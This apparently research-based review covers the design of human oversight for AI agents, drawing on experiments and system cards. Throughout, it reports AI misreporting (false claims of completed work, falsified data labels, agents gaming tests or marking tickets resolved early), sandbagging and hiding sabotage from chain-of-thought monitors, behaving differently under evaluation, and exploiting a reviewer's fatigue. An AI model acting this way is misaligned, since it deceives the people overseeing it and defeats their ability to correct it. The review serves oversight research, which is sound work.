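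The AI ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Each participant played three games with a version that had a theory-of-mind module and three with a version that didn't, without being told how the versions differed. Every 75 time steps, the module used the game's history to write a description of the person's habits and plans, which the AI used to choose its actions.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the participants into four groups according to who could send messages. People chose from 11 prepared messages, such as a request for an ingredient, while the AI wrote its own in fewer than ten words. After exclusions, 68 participants remained, with 16 to 18 in each group. The table shows the average of their best scores.

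| Who could send messages | AI without the module | AI with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score, though the AI's share of the work was about 2 percentage points higher with it. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had tested both versions with a scripted partner and concluded that the module significantly improved performance, with an average score of 136 with it and 115.5 without it. But they played only ten games with each version, and the scores varied so much that the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the module may never have helped much.

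This task may also have been poorly suited to showing a benefit. Either player could make a burger alone, and both could see everything in the kitchen. Each could often respond to what the other did, such as picking up a plate, without a theory about the other's plans.

### More messages, lower scores

Teams did worst when both sides could send messages and best when neither could. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the effort of communicating during a fast game. Participants said that sending messages got in the way of cooking and that the AI's messages were hard to follow.

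Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, so the effort of sending them can explain only part of the difference. Reading the AI's messages may have been more distracting. The groups also contained different people, so differences in skill could have contributed. The result is a good reason to test whether messages help in a fast task, but it is weak evidence about email, where the user can take her time.

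Some participants found the AI's messages useful because they could avoid a job the AI had already claimed. Others noticed that its actions didn't match its messages. Most judged the AI by what it did, and felt that it understood them when it took on work that complemented their own.

### Feeling understood without doing better

After each game, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the AI understood them. Zhang and colleagues report significantly higher ratings for the AI with the module in every group. But in their table of averages, the group in which only the person could send messages rated the AI lower with the module (3.59 out of 5) than without it (4.00).

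The two figures may have been swapped. As printed, the table gives an average difference of less than 0.1 points across all participants. With the figures swapped, the difference is about 0.3, which fits the reported effect much better. Either way, the effect is fairly small.

This could weaken oversight. If a user feels that an AI understands her, she may expect it to do what she wants and check its work less, even though the work is no better. The group head might stop reading drafts from an agent that seems to know her well, and miss a leak she would have caught before.

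The kitchen experiment doesn't show that this happens, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure trust. The closest item on their questionnaire was whether the AI was good at the game, and participants rated both versions 4.18 out of 5 on average. So participants who felt better understood didn't think the AI was more skilful. But they could see their score throughout the game. The group head has no score for her email agent, so she may have little to judge it by except how well it seems to know her.

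### An AI that considers what people think it is doing

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit from modelling what people believe about the AI. In one example, a person and an AI need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person, so an AI that assumes she will take it whatever the AI does makes the long trip to the extinguisher. An AI that expects her to watch it can walk towards the hydrant instead. She sees this and goes for the extinguisher, which cuts the longer of the two trips from 12 steps to 9.

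This AI uses a second-order belief, which is its estimate of what she thinks it is trying to do. To build their model, Yu and colleagues first recorded 190 people moving around an 8-by-8 grid towards assigned goals. A model trained on these moves predicted new people's moves correctly 79% of the time, compared with 45% when assuming that people take the shortest path. They then assumed that a person watching the AI expects it to move as a human would and infers its goal from its moves using Bayes' rule.

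In a second experiment, 300 participants watched a few moves and guessed where each player was going. With ordinary AI policies, they were right only 55–60% of the time, slightly better than chance. They did significantly better when Yu and colleagues trained the AI to make its goal easier to infer.

In the main test, 400 participants each played 30 games with one of five AIs. The person and the AI could each reach a star or a triangle, and they scored only if both ended up at the same shape. They couldn't communicate or collide. The AI that took people's beliefs about its goal into account had the best team results. It did significantly better than an AI that modelled only how people move, and better than two AIs trained to work with many different partners.

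The gain depends on whether the person is watching the AI. With simulated people who inferred the AI's goal, the belief-modelling AI scored 0.77 and the next best scored 0.66. With simulated people who ignored the AI, the belief-modelling AI scored 0.58, while the AI that modelled only their movements scored 0.63. The belief-modelling AI's success with real participants suggests that enough of them were watching and responding. The choice of goal mattered more in this game than in the kitchen, because a player who went to the wrong shape earned nothing.

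### When the model doesn't fit the person

An AI that reasons one level deeper than its partner should be able to predict the partner's action and choose the one that best complements it. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) tested this with a rescue game in which a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they should go together, so that the firefighter can hold back the flames while the medic works, and sometimes they should split up because neither room has enough victims for both.

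Seow and colleagues built two AI partners using instance-based learning, the theory that Fuchs and colleagues used for their simulated human. The level-1 AI learned which rooms led to good results and ignored its partner. The level-2 AI assumed that its partner was a level-1 learner, predicted which room that partner would choose, and picked the best room given that prediction. In simulations, teams with one AI of each level did best, especially when the two needed to split up.

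The level-2 AI's advantage disappeared with real people. Seow and colleagues analysed 194 participants, who couldn't see what their partner chose and so should have behaved like level-1 learners. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams with the level-2 AI averaged 0.64 and teams with the level-1 AI averaged 0.65. A partner that chose at random reached 0.54 and one that played optimally reached 0.86, so there was room for improvement.

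The level-2 AI had the right kind of model, but it used standard settings rather than ones fitted to the person it was playing with. The model predicted people's choices correctly at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Seow and colleagues fitted it to each participant's choices after the experiment, its accuracy reached 80% within the first 15 rounds.

Seow and colleagues then replayed the recorded choices with a level-2 AI that used the fitted model. This AI did better than the original when the person and the AI needed to split up. The comparison favors the new AI because its model was fitted to choices that a real partner wouldn't have made yet. The recorded participants also couldn't react to what the new AI did. Seow and colleagues mention that the original result might also be explained by some participants imagining what their partner would do, even though they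 couldn't see it.

The models in the chess study and in Yu and colleagues' experiment learned from large amounts of human play in the same task, whereas Seow and colleagues used a general theory with default settings. That difference may matter more than how many levels of belief an AI represents. Even with plenty of data, the chess model misjudged the strongest players, so a designer can't assume that a model that works for most users will work for all.

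### Language models as judges of what a user believes

An assistant based on a language model can describe a user's beliefs in words without being fitted to that user's data. In the kitchen experiment, GPT-4o mini did this throughout the game, but Zhang and colleagues measured only scores and ratings and didn't check whether the descriptions were correct. Scores didn't improve, which could be because the descriptions were wrong, the AI didn't act on them properly, or the game didn't reward understanding a partner. A benchmark of inferred beliefs such as *BASIS* can test only the first explanation. Newer language models are also much more capable, so the kitchen result is weak evidence about current assistants.

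Seow and colleagues counted how often the AI predicted its partner correctly, which allowed them to offer an explanation for their disappointing result. A developer could track predictions in an email assistant too. Before each draft goes to the user, the assistant would record a prediction of whether she will approve, edit or stop it, and of what she believes about the facts. The developer could compare these predictions with her decisions and occasionally ask her what she believed. If the assistant predicts her decisions well but gets her beliefs wrong, it has learned when she will intervene but not why.

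## When an AI can change what its overseer believes

The assistant in the email example can avoid an override by changing the draft or by changing what the group head believes about it. Attaching the co-author's message would give her accurate information, while labelling the draft "routine reply" might only give her less reason to check it.

The AIs in the driving and food-gathering simulations could only choose a different action, because nothing they did could change the person's beliefs about the task. An AI that writes summaries, filters lists or reports on its own work can also change what the person believes.

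### Why a well-meaning AI may hide things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI may hide information from a person even when their goals don't conflict. In these games, the AI and the person share a reward, but each may see only part of the situation. An action counts as observation interference if the AI had another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the person more information. One observation gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true situation, for example by deleting lines, but couldn't do the reverse.

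In one example, a user wants to install CUDA, which lets programs run on a graphics card, and asks for a list of available versions. Only some of them work with her other software, and the AI knows which ones but she doesn't. The AI can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. The payoff is 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. If the AI shows her all six, she has to guess, and the average payoff is 1/3. If it removes the four that won't work, either remaining choice gives a payoff of 1. The AI therefore has to interfere to get the best result, even though its goal is identical to hers. She doesn't need to know that the AI has shortened the list.

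This seems to contradict the rule that free information can't make a decision worse on average. Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by distinguishing a single action from a whole policy. A user who doesn't know why versions are missing learns less from the short list than from the full one. If she knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list, because it shows which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has a best solution in which the AI's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

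That is reassuring only if she knows the policy and the AI knows everything relevant. If she plans to update her other software tomorrow, she may need one of the removed versions, but she can't overrule the AI's choice because she doesn't know it made one.

### When the incentive disappears

If the person plays as well as possible and the AI has no private information, the AI never needs to interfere with what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an AI installs software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the AI turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked. This raises the average value from 0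 to 0.5, so the best AI turns logging on even though the log will show when its installation failed.

A communication channel can also remove the incentive to interfere. If the AI could write to the CUDA user, it could show her all six versions and tell her which two work. The proof assumes that she can read the messages without effort and understand them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always holds in practice, so they expect interference to remain relevant even for assistants that can send text.

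### A person who judges immediate outcomes

Both of these results assume that the person responds to the AI's policy in the best possible way. If she instead picks whatever gives her the best immediate result, the AI has another reason to interfere, because her choices may not reveal what it needs to know.

Suppose a user is choosing today between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. She cares a little about the brand of the ordinary processor and a lot about whether a machine is built around ordinary processors or graphics processors. The AI doesn't know her preferences and will later have to choose between these two types of machine for her.

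Suppose the right type is worth 10 to her and the right brand is worth 1. If the AI describes the machines correctly, she picks her favourite brand and gains 1. The AI learns nothing about which type she prefers, so it later picks the right type only half the time, and the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it falsely labels one machine as a graphics machine, it learns from her choice which type she wants. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the AI later picks the right type, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

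She could have told the AI the same thing without the false label by using her choice as a code, with the first machine meaning "graphics" and the second meaning "ordinary". But they would have had to agree on the code beforehand, and she would sometimes have had to take the brand she likes less. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. A channel from the AI to the user doesn't help, because she has the information the AI lacks. If both can send messages freely, she can say what she prefers and the incentive disappears. They add that asking is reasonable for one decision but cumbersome when the AI has many to make.

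The false label is harder to defend than the shortened list. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities, however much the AI hides. But most users don't know their assistant's policy, so one who believes the label is choosing a machine that doesn't match its description.

### A person who errs at random

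Someone who sometimes picks the wrong option may also do better with less information. In another example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The AI can show her a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Neither the user nor the AI has private information.

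Suppose she picks the better setting with probability *1 / (1 + exp(−d))*, where *d* is how much better she expects it to be. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4, so she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she almost never errs when the difference is 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is 1, so her average falls to 3.86. The summary helps because it makes her treat the less important choice as more important than it is.

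The gain is under 2% and depends on the numbers chosen. If the better setting were worth 1 or 2, the manual would do slightly better, at 1.25 against 1.23. So human error is not a general reason to tell people less. Emmons and colleagues prove only that, for any fixed degree of randomness, there is some game in which hiding information is best. Garber and colleagues found a related effect, in which a person who ignores the AI's policy does better when she sees less. A channel for sharing private information wouldn't remove the incentive in the settings example, because there is no private information to share.

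Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper who chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, the AI sees the second for some of them, and the AI can hide products from her. When the AI saw none of the second numbers, hiding products only made the results worse. Hiding products became more useful as the AI saw more of those numbers.

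When the shopper chose almost at random and the AI had seen two of the second numbers, the AI's best policy was to hide four of the five products. This raises the average value from 1.0 to about 1.2. The shopper can still select a product, but only one is left, so the AI makes the choice. The shopper is a program, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### Training that rewards appearances

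In these games, the AI hides things to improve the outcome for the person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives an AI a different incentive, because it rewards whatever evaluators rate highly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the AI did. They describe two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI gets better ratings by making people overestimate its results more.
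- **Overjustification:** the AI makes people underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result.

Lang and colleagues use the analogy of a doctoral student who meets with her advisor for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about what she did, but they have no time to decide what she should do next.

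They prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best gets higher ratings than the truly best policy but performs worse. Its rating minus its real value is then larger than the truly best policy's, which is possible only if the evaluator overestimates the AI more or underestimates it less. The proof assumes that the same conduct always produces the same observations.

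Their first example is another CUDA installation, this time by an AI that can hide error messages. The following values are invented. A working installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −6, because the user has to find the problem herself. Not trying is worth 0. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the AI hid a failure or never tried, so she values that log at −3. That is better than the −4 she gives an honest error message, so training teaches the AI to hide its errors. Training would stop teaching this only if she thought the probability of a hidden failure was more than two-thirds.

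More suspicion isn't a general solution either. In the second example, a successful installation of another package leaves no message unless the AI asks for a long log, which the evaluator would prefer not to read. Suppose a success is worth 5 with an empty log and 4 with a long one. If she thinks an empty log means success less than 80% of the time, the long log gets the better rating and the AI overjustifies. If she is more trusting, the AI can get the same good rating by skipping the installation, which also leaves an empty log.

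In small experiments with a simulated evaluator, the AI's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning system a correct model of what the evaluator could see and would conclude, it found the truly best policy in three of four cases, though they considered one of these successes luck. Standard training found it in none. In later work on belief models, Lang and Forré try to make this kind of correction practical.

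None of this requires the AI to intend to mislead anyone. Training strengthens whatever earned good ratings, and hiding an error can earn them.

### Misleading reports from current models

Current models sometimes report work they haven't done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false claims about completed work, Sol misled users four times as often as Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. The rate of false reports can therefore fall a lot from one model to the next. These reports resemble deceptive inflation, but the tests don't show that training on human feedback caused them.

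Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do.

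So Astra can mislead a person about its work, at least in a simulation. The drop to zero suggests that the falsification depended on what seemed to be at stake rather than on a settled aim to deceive. Another possible explanation is that Astra behaved well because it thought it was being tested.

### Recognising a test

According to OpenAI, Apollo found references to being evaluated in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this much evaluation awareness and only three days of testing.

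The issue extends beyond one company. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. They also cite an earlier Apollo finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

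Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked directly. A model that can recognise a test may not think about it unprompted, and may not change its behaviour even if it does. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored and acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Its monitoring system flagged some cases of models acting this way, but OpenAI notes that this judgement relies on interpreting the model's reasoning and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

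Much of this awareness may also have a harmless explanation. Many tests look artificial, and a system trained on huge amounts of text may simply notice. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that six openly available models internally represent the difference between tests and ordinary conversations. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, this distinction was already present after the initial training on text, before developers had trained the models to behave as assistants, so it didn't begin as a way to fool the people who later trained or tested them.

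The same study gives a reason not to rely on models to say when they recognise a test. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of test awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which outputs showed it, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal, some models more often mentioned being tested, so the signal can affect what a model writes.

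A model can also look worse than it is because it recognises a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it makes such attacks only when it correctly believes the setting is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems. The institute doesn't yet know how much this reasoning influenced Astra's actions.

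One worry for oversight is that a model might behave well when it expects someone to look and badly when it doesn't. The agents that Langlois and Everitt trained with evolution strategies did this in a small simulation. On tasks where neither Astra nor Sol mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. Astra's better conduct therefore doesn't seem to depend on openly noticing the test, though it could have been aware of the test without saying so.

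### Reasoning that reveals less

If a model's behavior in tests is hard to interpret, an overseer can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Developers use other AI models to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. Here too, an override depends on a belief that something is wrong, so nobody will step in if the monitor flags nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It can deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor noticing, and can sometimes hide sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they mainly show that it can. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

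Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and shorter reasoning gives a monitor less evidence. OpenAI found that the gap mostly closed when it compared reasoning of the same length, although in two kinds of test Astra's reasoning remained less revealing. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, so a missing explanation may only mean that it didn't need one. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

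The increase in control is harder to explain. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause this by grading the reasoning directly, and it is still investigating. In one test, merely telling Astra about a monitor made it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape detection. This is close to the mechanism in this section, because information about the overseer changed what the overseer could see, but the test doesn't show why Astra wrote less.

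OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so misconduct that requires long written reasoning should still be easier to catch than misconduct that requires little.

### Arguments that people can't check

An AI can also change an overseer's mind by arguing with her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's views on British policy issues by about 14 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, while elite debaters changed them by about 8 points more. In a separate experiment, the AI increased donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

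The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

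Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for political opinions, but it helps little when someone has to decide within a minute whether to override.

The AIs in these experiments were instructed to persuade, so the results don't show that assistants try to talk their overseers out of overrides. The participants also weren't reviewing an AI's work, and someone who knows the subject or can check the facts may be harder to sway. Persuasion can also help an overseer. If the email assistant gives the group head a correct reason to send a draft, she should change her mind. But if it gives her 300 words of reasons and she has one minute, she can't check most of them, and she may approve a bad draft because the case for it sounds thorough.

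## Designing override and delegation

A designer influences the group head's decisions by choosing which drafts wait for her approval, how long they wait, what she sees in the meantime and what the agent does if she refuses. For example, giving her one minute to read 300 words of reasons influences what she will decide. Evidence about how delegation goes wrong in practice can guide these choices.

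### How delegation fails in practice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Microsoft and Georgia Tech, October 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. The researchers picked out 120 accounts of failures, sorted them into categories, and then had a language model search increasingly large samples for kinds of failure they had missed. They included cases in which the agent did the work in a way the user didn't expect, for example by rewriting a text when she had only asked for advice, but not cases in which it simply couldn't fix a bug.

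They arrived at 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. Checked against human labels, about 95% of its labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures.

| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | Ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
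| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of its authority | Takes a consequential step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social behaviour | Gives in to the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | Reveals customers' names and booking times | 2.5% |
| Gaming the check | Skips the failing tests it was supposed to fix | 1.9% |

The most common single categories were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%).

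The researchers also surveyed 73 people who often use agents. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The most common failure in the survey was an agent giving in to the user against the evidence, which 15 of 17 people had experienced. Only 11 of 17 had seen an agent keep running without making progress, and the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated. People may post about an agent that wasted their time but not about one that agreed with them too readily. The survey counts people who have ever experienced a failure, so a designer can't use either ranking to estimate how likely the next task is to fail.

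Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easily they would notice it. They expected the more serious categories to be harder to notice. Getting round a security control scored 4.2 out of 5 for seriousness, while asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.9. Taking a consequential step without asking was among the serious failures that participants expected to miss. Reddit users reported it more than three times as often as unnecessary questions (276 cases against 81).

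These figures seem to favour agents that ask more, but people who are asked too many questions learn to stop reading them. Someone who approves a bad action without reading the request will probably complain about the action, not the 50 harmless requests that came before it.

### Which actions should wait for approval

*Intelligent AI Delegation* argues for stricter control when an action is hard to undo, when failure would be serious, or when nobody can easily check the result. By this standard, the email agent could file messages and write drafts on its own, but it should wait before sending anything outside the group. If a result is too hard to check, the paper recommends splitting the task until each part has a result someone can verify.

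Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that approval prompts can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. People may then approve them out of habit, and having to confirm every action can remove the benefit of delegating. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that checking long reasoning and switching between tasks make errors harder to find. It borrows the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle, to ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue.

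Neither paper measures approval fatigue. Zhu and Cai point out that the studies of Magentic-UI, a research prototype with approval steps, don't show whether supervision that relies heavily on approvals keeps working over long periods or with many tasks. Baum and colleagues cite older research on automation showing that people are bad at sustained monitoring because their attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. So approval fatigue is a reasonable worry, but designers have no established figure for how many requests a day are too many.

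### An illustrative example: 200 actions a day

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent takes 200 actions a day, and 4 of them are harmful. If it asks the user about all 200, she gets tired and catches only 30% of the harmful ones, or 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 a day. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include 3 of the 4 harmful ones, she has time to read them properly and catches 80%, or 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 a day. She stops twice as many harmful actions while answering a tenth as many questions.

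Asking about everything would be better if she caught more than 60% of the harmful actions among all 200, since 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, or if she caught fewer than 40% of those on the short list. Her catch rate on the short list could fall that low if nearly all the requests on it turn out to be fine and she starts to approve them automatically too.

The short list also helps only if the ranking puts enough harmful actions on it. If the 20 actions include only one harmful action, she stops 0.8 a day, fewer than she would by reviewing every action. If they include two, she stops 1.6, which is more than she would by reviewing every action. A random selection of 20 would contain only 0.4 harmful actions on average.

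The example also treats all harm as equal. Suppose she would lose 1 from each harmful action on the short list and *L* from the one left off it. Asking about everything then prevents an average loss of 0.3 × (3 + *L*), while the short list prevents 2.4, so asking about everything is better when *L* is above 5. A ranking based on familiar warning signs might well miss an unusual action that does far more damage than the rest.

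An agent that ranks its own actions for review also decides which ones people see. If it does better by avoiding questions, it could learn to describe its actions so that they fall just below the review threshold. A designer can reduce this risk by having a separate program do the ranking and by adding to the review ten actions picked at random each day from the other 180. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, the random checks would stop the remaining harmful action among those 180 only about once in three weeks. The checks are mainly useful for estimating how often the ranking misses harmful actions.

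The choice between fewer interruptions and more chances to intervene therefore depends on how well the designer knows the agent. When the agent is new, nobody knows which actions are risky, so there is a good case for asking the user about more of them. Once the ranking of actions by risk has a track record, most of those questions distract the user from the risky cases. A designer could start with many questions and reduce them later, but by then the user may have formed a habit of clicking "approve".

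### Harm that no single approval would catch

Some harm is visible only across many actions. Baum and colleagues imagine the email agent declining meetings for a week. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall disproportionately on them. The group head would object to this pattern, but she could miss it even if she reviewed every refusal separately.

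For such cases, Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work, such as answering routine mail within a day
- the limits of the agent's authority, such as sending nothing unpublished to journalists
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as the importance of supervising students
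- triggers for handing a decision back to her, such as a third refusal to the same student

The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards, she reviews its record across many actions and revises the agenda. If she sees from the week's refusals that she cares more about student meetings than she had written down, she adds that. She can still intervene while the agent is working, because the triggers specify when it must come back to her.

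Nobody can write down everything they care about in advance, so the proposal lets each review add what the last version left out. The proposal requires regular time and attention, and Baum and colleagues expect it to fail in practice if the person has no support. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection records that satisfy a checklist without changing what the agent does. Their account is philosophical, and they leave it to future studies to find out how people write agendas and how many records they can inspect before they lose concentration.

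### What the person sees when the agent asks

An approval request usually includes the agent's own account of what it is about to do or has done. Misrepresentation made up 17% of the failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*, so that account isn't enough to base an approval on. One participant said they now review the actual code changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

Showing everything in a chronological log doesn't solve the problem either, because the user still has to work out which steps matter. The researchers recommend a preview of the whole task before it starts, updates that group actions by goal while it runs, and evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, when it ends.

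The request about the draft to the journalist could show the recipient, the sentence that describes the result, and the co-author's original message. The agent could also ask whether anyone has objected to discussing the result. The group head is more likely to mention the phone call in response to that question than when shown a button marked "approve". The agent should also explain why it is asking, since a user who knows when it normally asks will infer something from being asked.

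Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing users how reliable an AI is at the particular kind of task. The data come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. Gu grouped the prompts into 30 types and calculated two figures for each. The capability profile is how often each model wins on that type of task, and the coordination-risk cue is how often the comparison ends in a tie. A new request would then go through these steps:

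1. The system shows the user what type of task it thinks this is, and she can correct it.
2. It chooses the model that wins most often on that type.
3. If ties are more common than a set threshold, it adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or a second model that checks the first.
4. It explains the choice to her and keeps a short log.

Cues like these could correct users' belief that an AI is about equally good at everything. Gu found that the task types help predict which model people will prefer and how difficult a prompt is, but did not test the cues themselves with users.

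The two figures are also imperfect guides to delegation. A model can win because people like its answers, even when those answers contain errors nobody noticed. Two models can tie because both did the job perfectly, so the risk cue could send easy tasks for extra checks. Gu treats ties as a sign of disagreement or ambiguity, not difficulty. An email assistant could use a more direct figure, such as the share of its past drafts to journalists that contained a mistake.

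### What an override does to the AI's objective

An agent scored by how rarely people override it could improve its score by asking less or by making its drafts harder to judge. Users in *Babysitting AI Agents* describe a similar case, in which a team measured a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. If overrides have no effect on an agent at all, though, it may repeat the same mistake every day.

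One option is to separate stopping the agent from teaching it. The stop takes effect immediately, whatever the agent's assessment of it, and leaves the agent's score unchanged. The system records what the person stopped and lets her pick a reason, such as "the facts are wrong", "I don't want this" or "not now". Someone reviews these records before they are used to change the agent's rules or training. The reasons help show whether the agent was wrong about the facts or about what the person wanted, which an override alone can't do. Giving a reason has to be optional, because every extra click makes overriding more work.

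Baum and colleagues add that a revision should reach the agent soon enough to affect the work the person reviews next, without retraining the whole system. For most users today, that means changing the prompt. Among survey participants who had experienced a failure, new instructions were the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of the long-term remedies they described. Participants who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions.

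The researchers see the experienced users as more pragmatic, and new instructions are easy to write, but ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure on Reddit. A mail server that refuses to send email to journalists works even if the agent ignores an instruction not to email them. Instructions may be getting more dependable, since the share of reported failures that involved instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months of posts, but restricting permissions is still safer for actions that nobody can undo.

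### Taking control back midway

Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Suppose the group head stops her agent after it has sent three of eight invitations. The button prevents the other five, but she still has to find out who received one and what the agent promised them. To take over effectively, she needs a record of the completed steps, a way to undo them where possible, and some assurance that the half-finished work won't cause trouble.

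*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for virtual and augmented reality, includes an agent whose proposals the user approves and can later reverse. In one of its examples, an AI drafts a queue of instructions for aircraft, and the air traffic manager can take back any of them before the system transmits it. An email agent could similarly hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. The delay would give the user time to change her mind without having to approve anything, but it wouldn't suit urgent messages.

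Stopping an agent's current task may not stop its other activity. An agent with permission to act every week will start again next week unless someone withdraws that permission. Zhu and Cai recommend that lasting permissions come with conditions for renewal, a way to revoke them, spending limits and a record for later review. Agents can also start helper agents, sometimes with more authority than the user intended, so a stop has to reach the helpers too. If a designer blocks a tool, the agent may still be able to do the same thing through the program's ordinary screens, so Zhu and Cai want the same controls on both routes.

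Some agents can't stop even when they try. One Reddit user reported that an agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A time or spending limit enforced by software outside the agent would have ended the loop even if nobody had noticed it.

### What the AI may infer and store about the person

Suppose the email agent records that the group head rarely reads drafts properly after six. It could use this to improve her oversight, by holding risky drafts until the morning, or to defeat it, by submitting them just after six.

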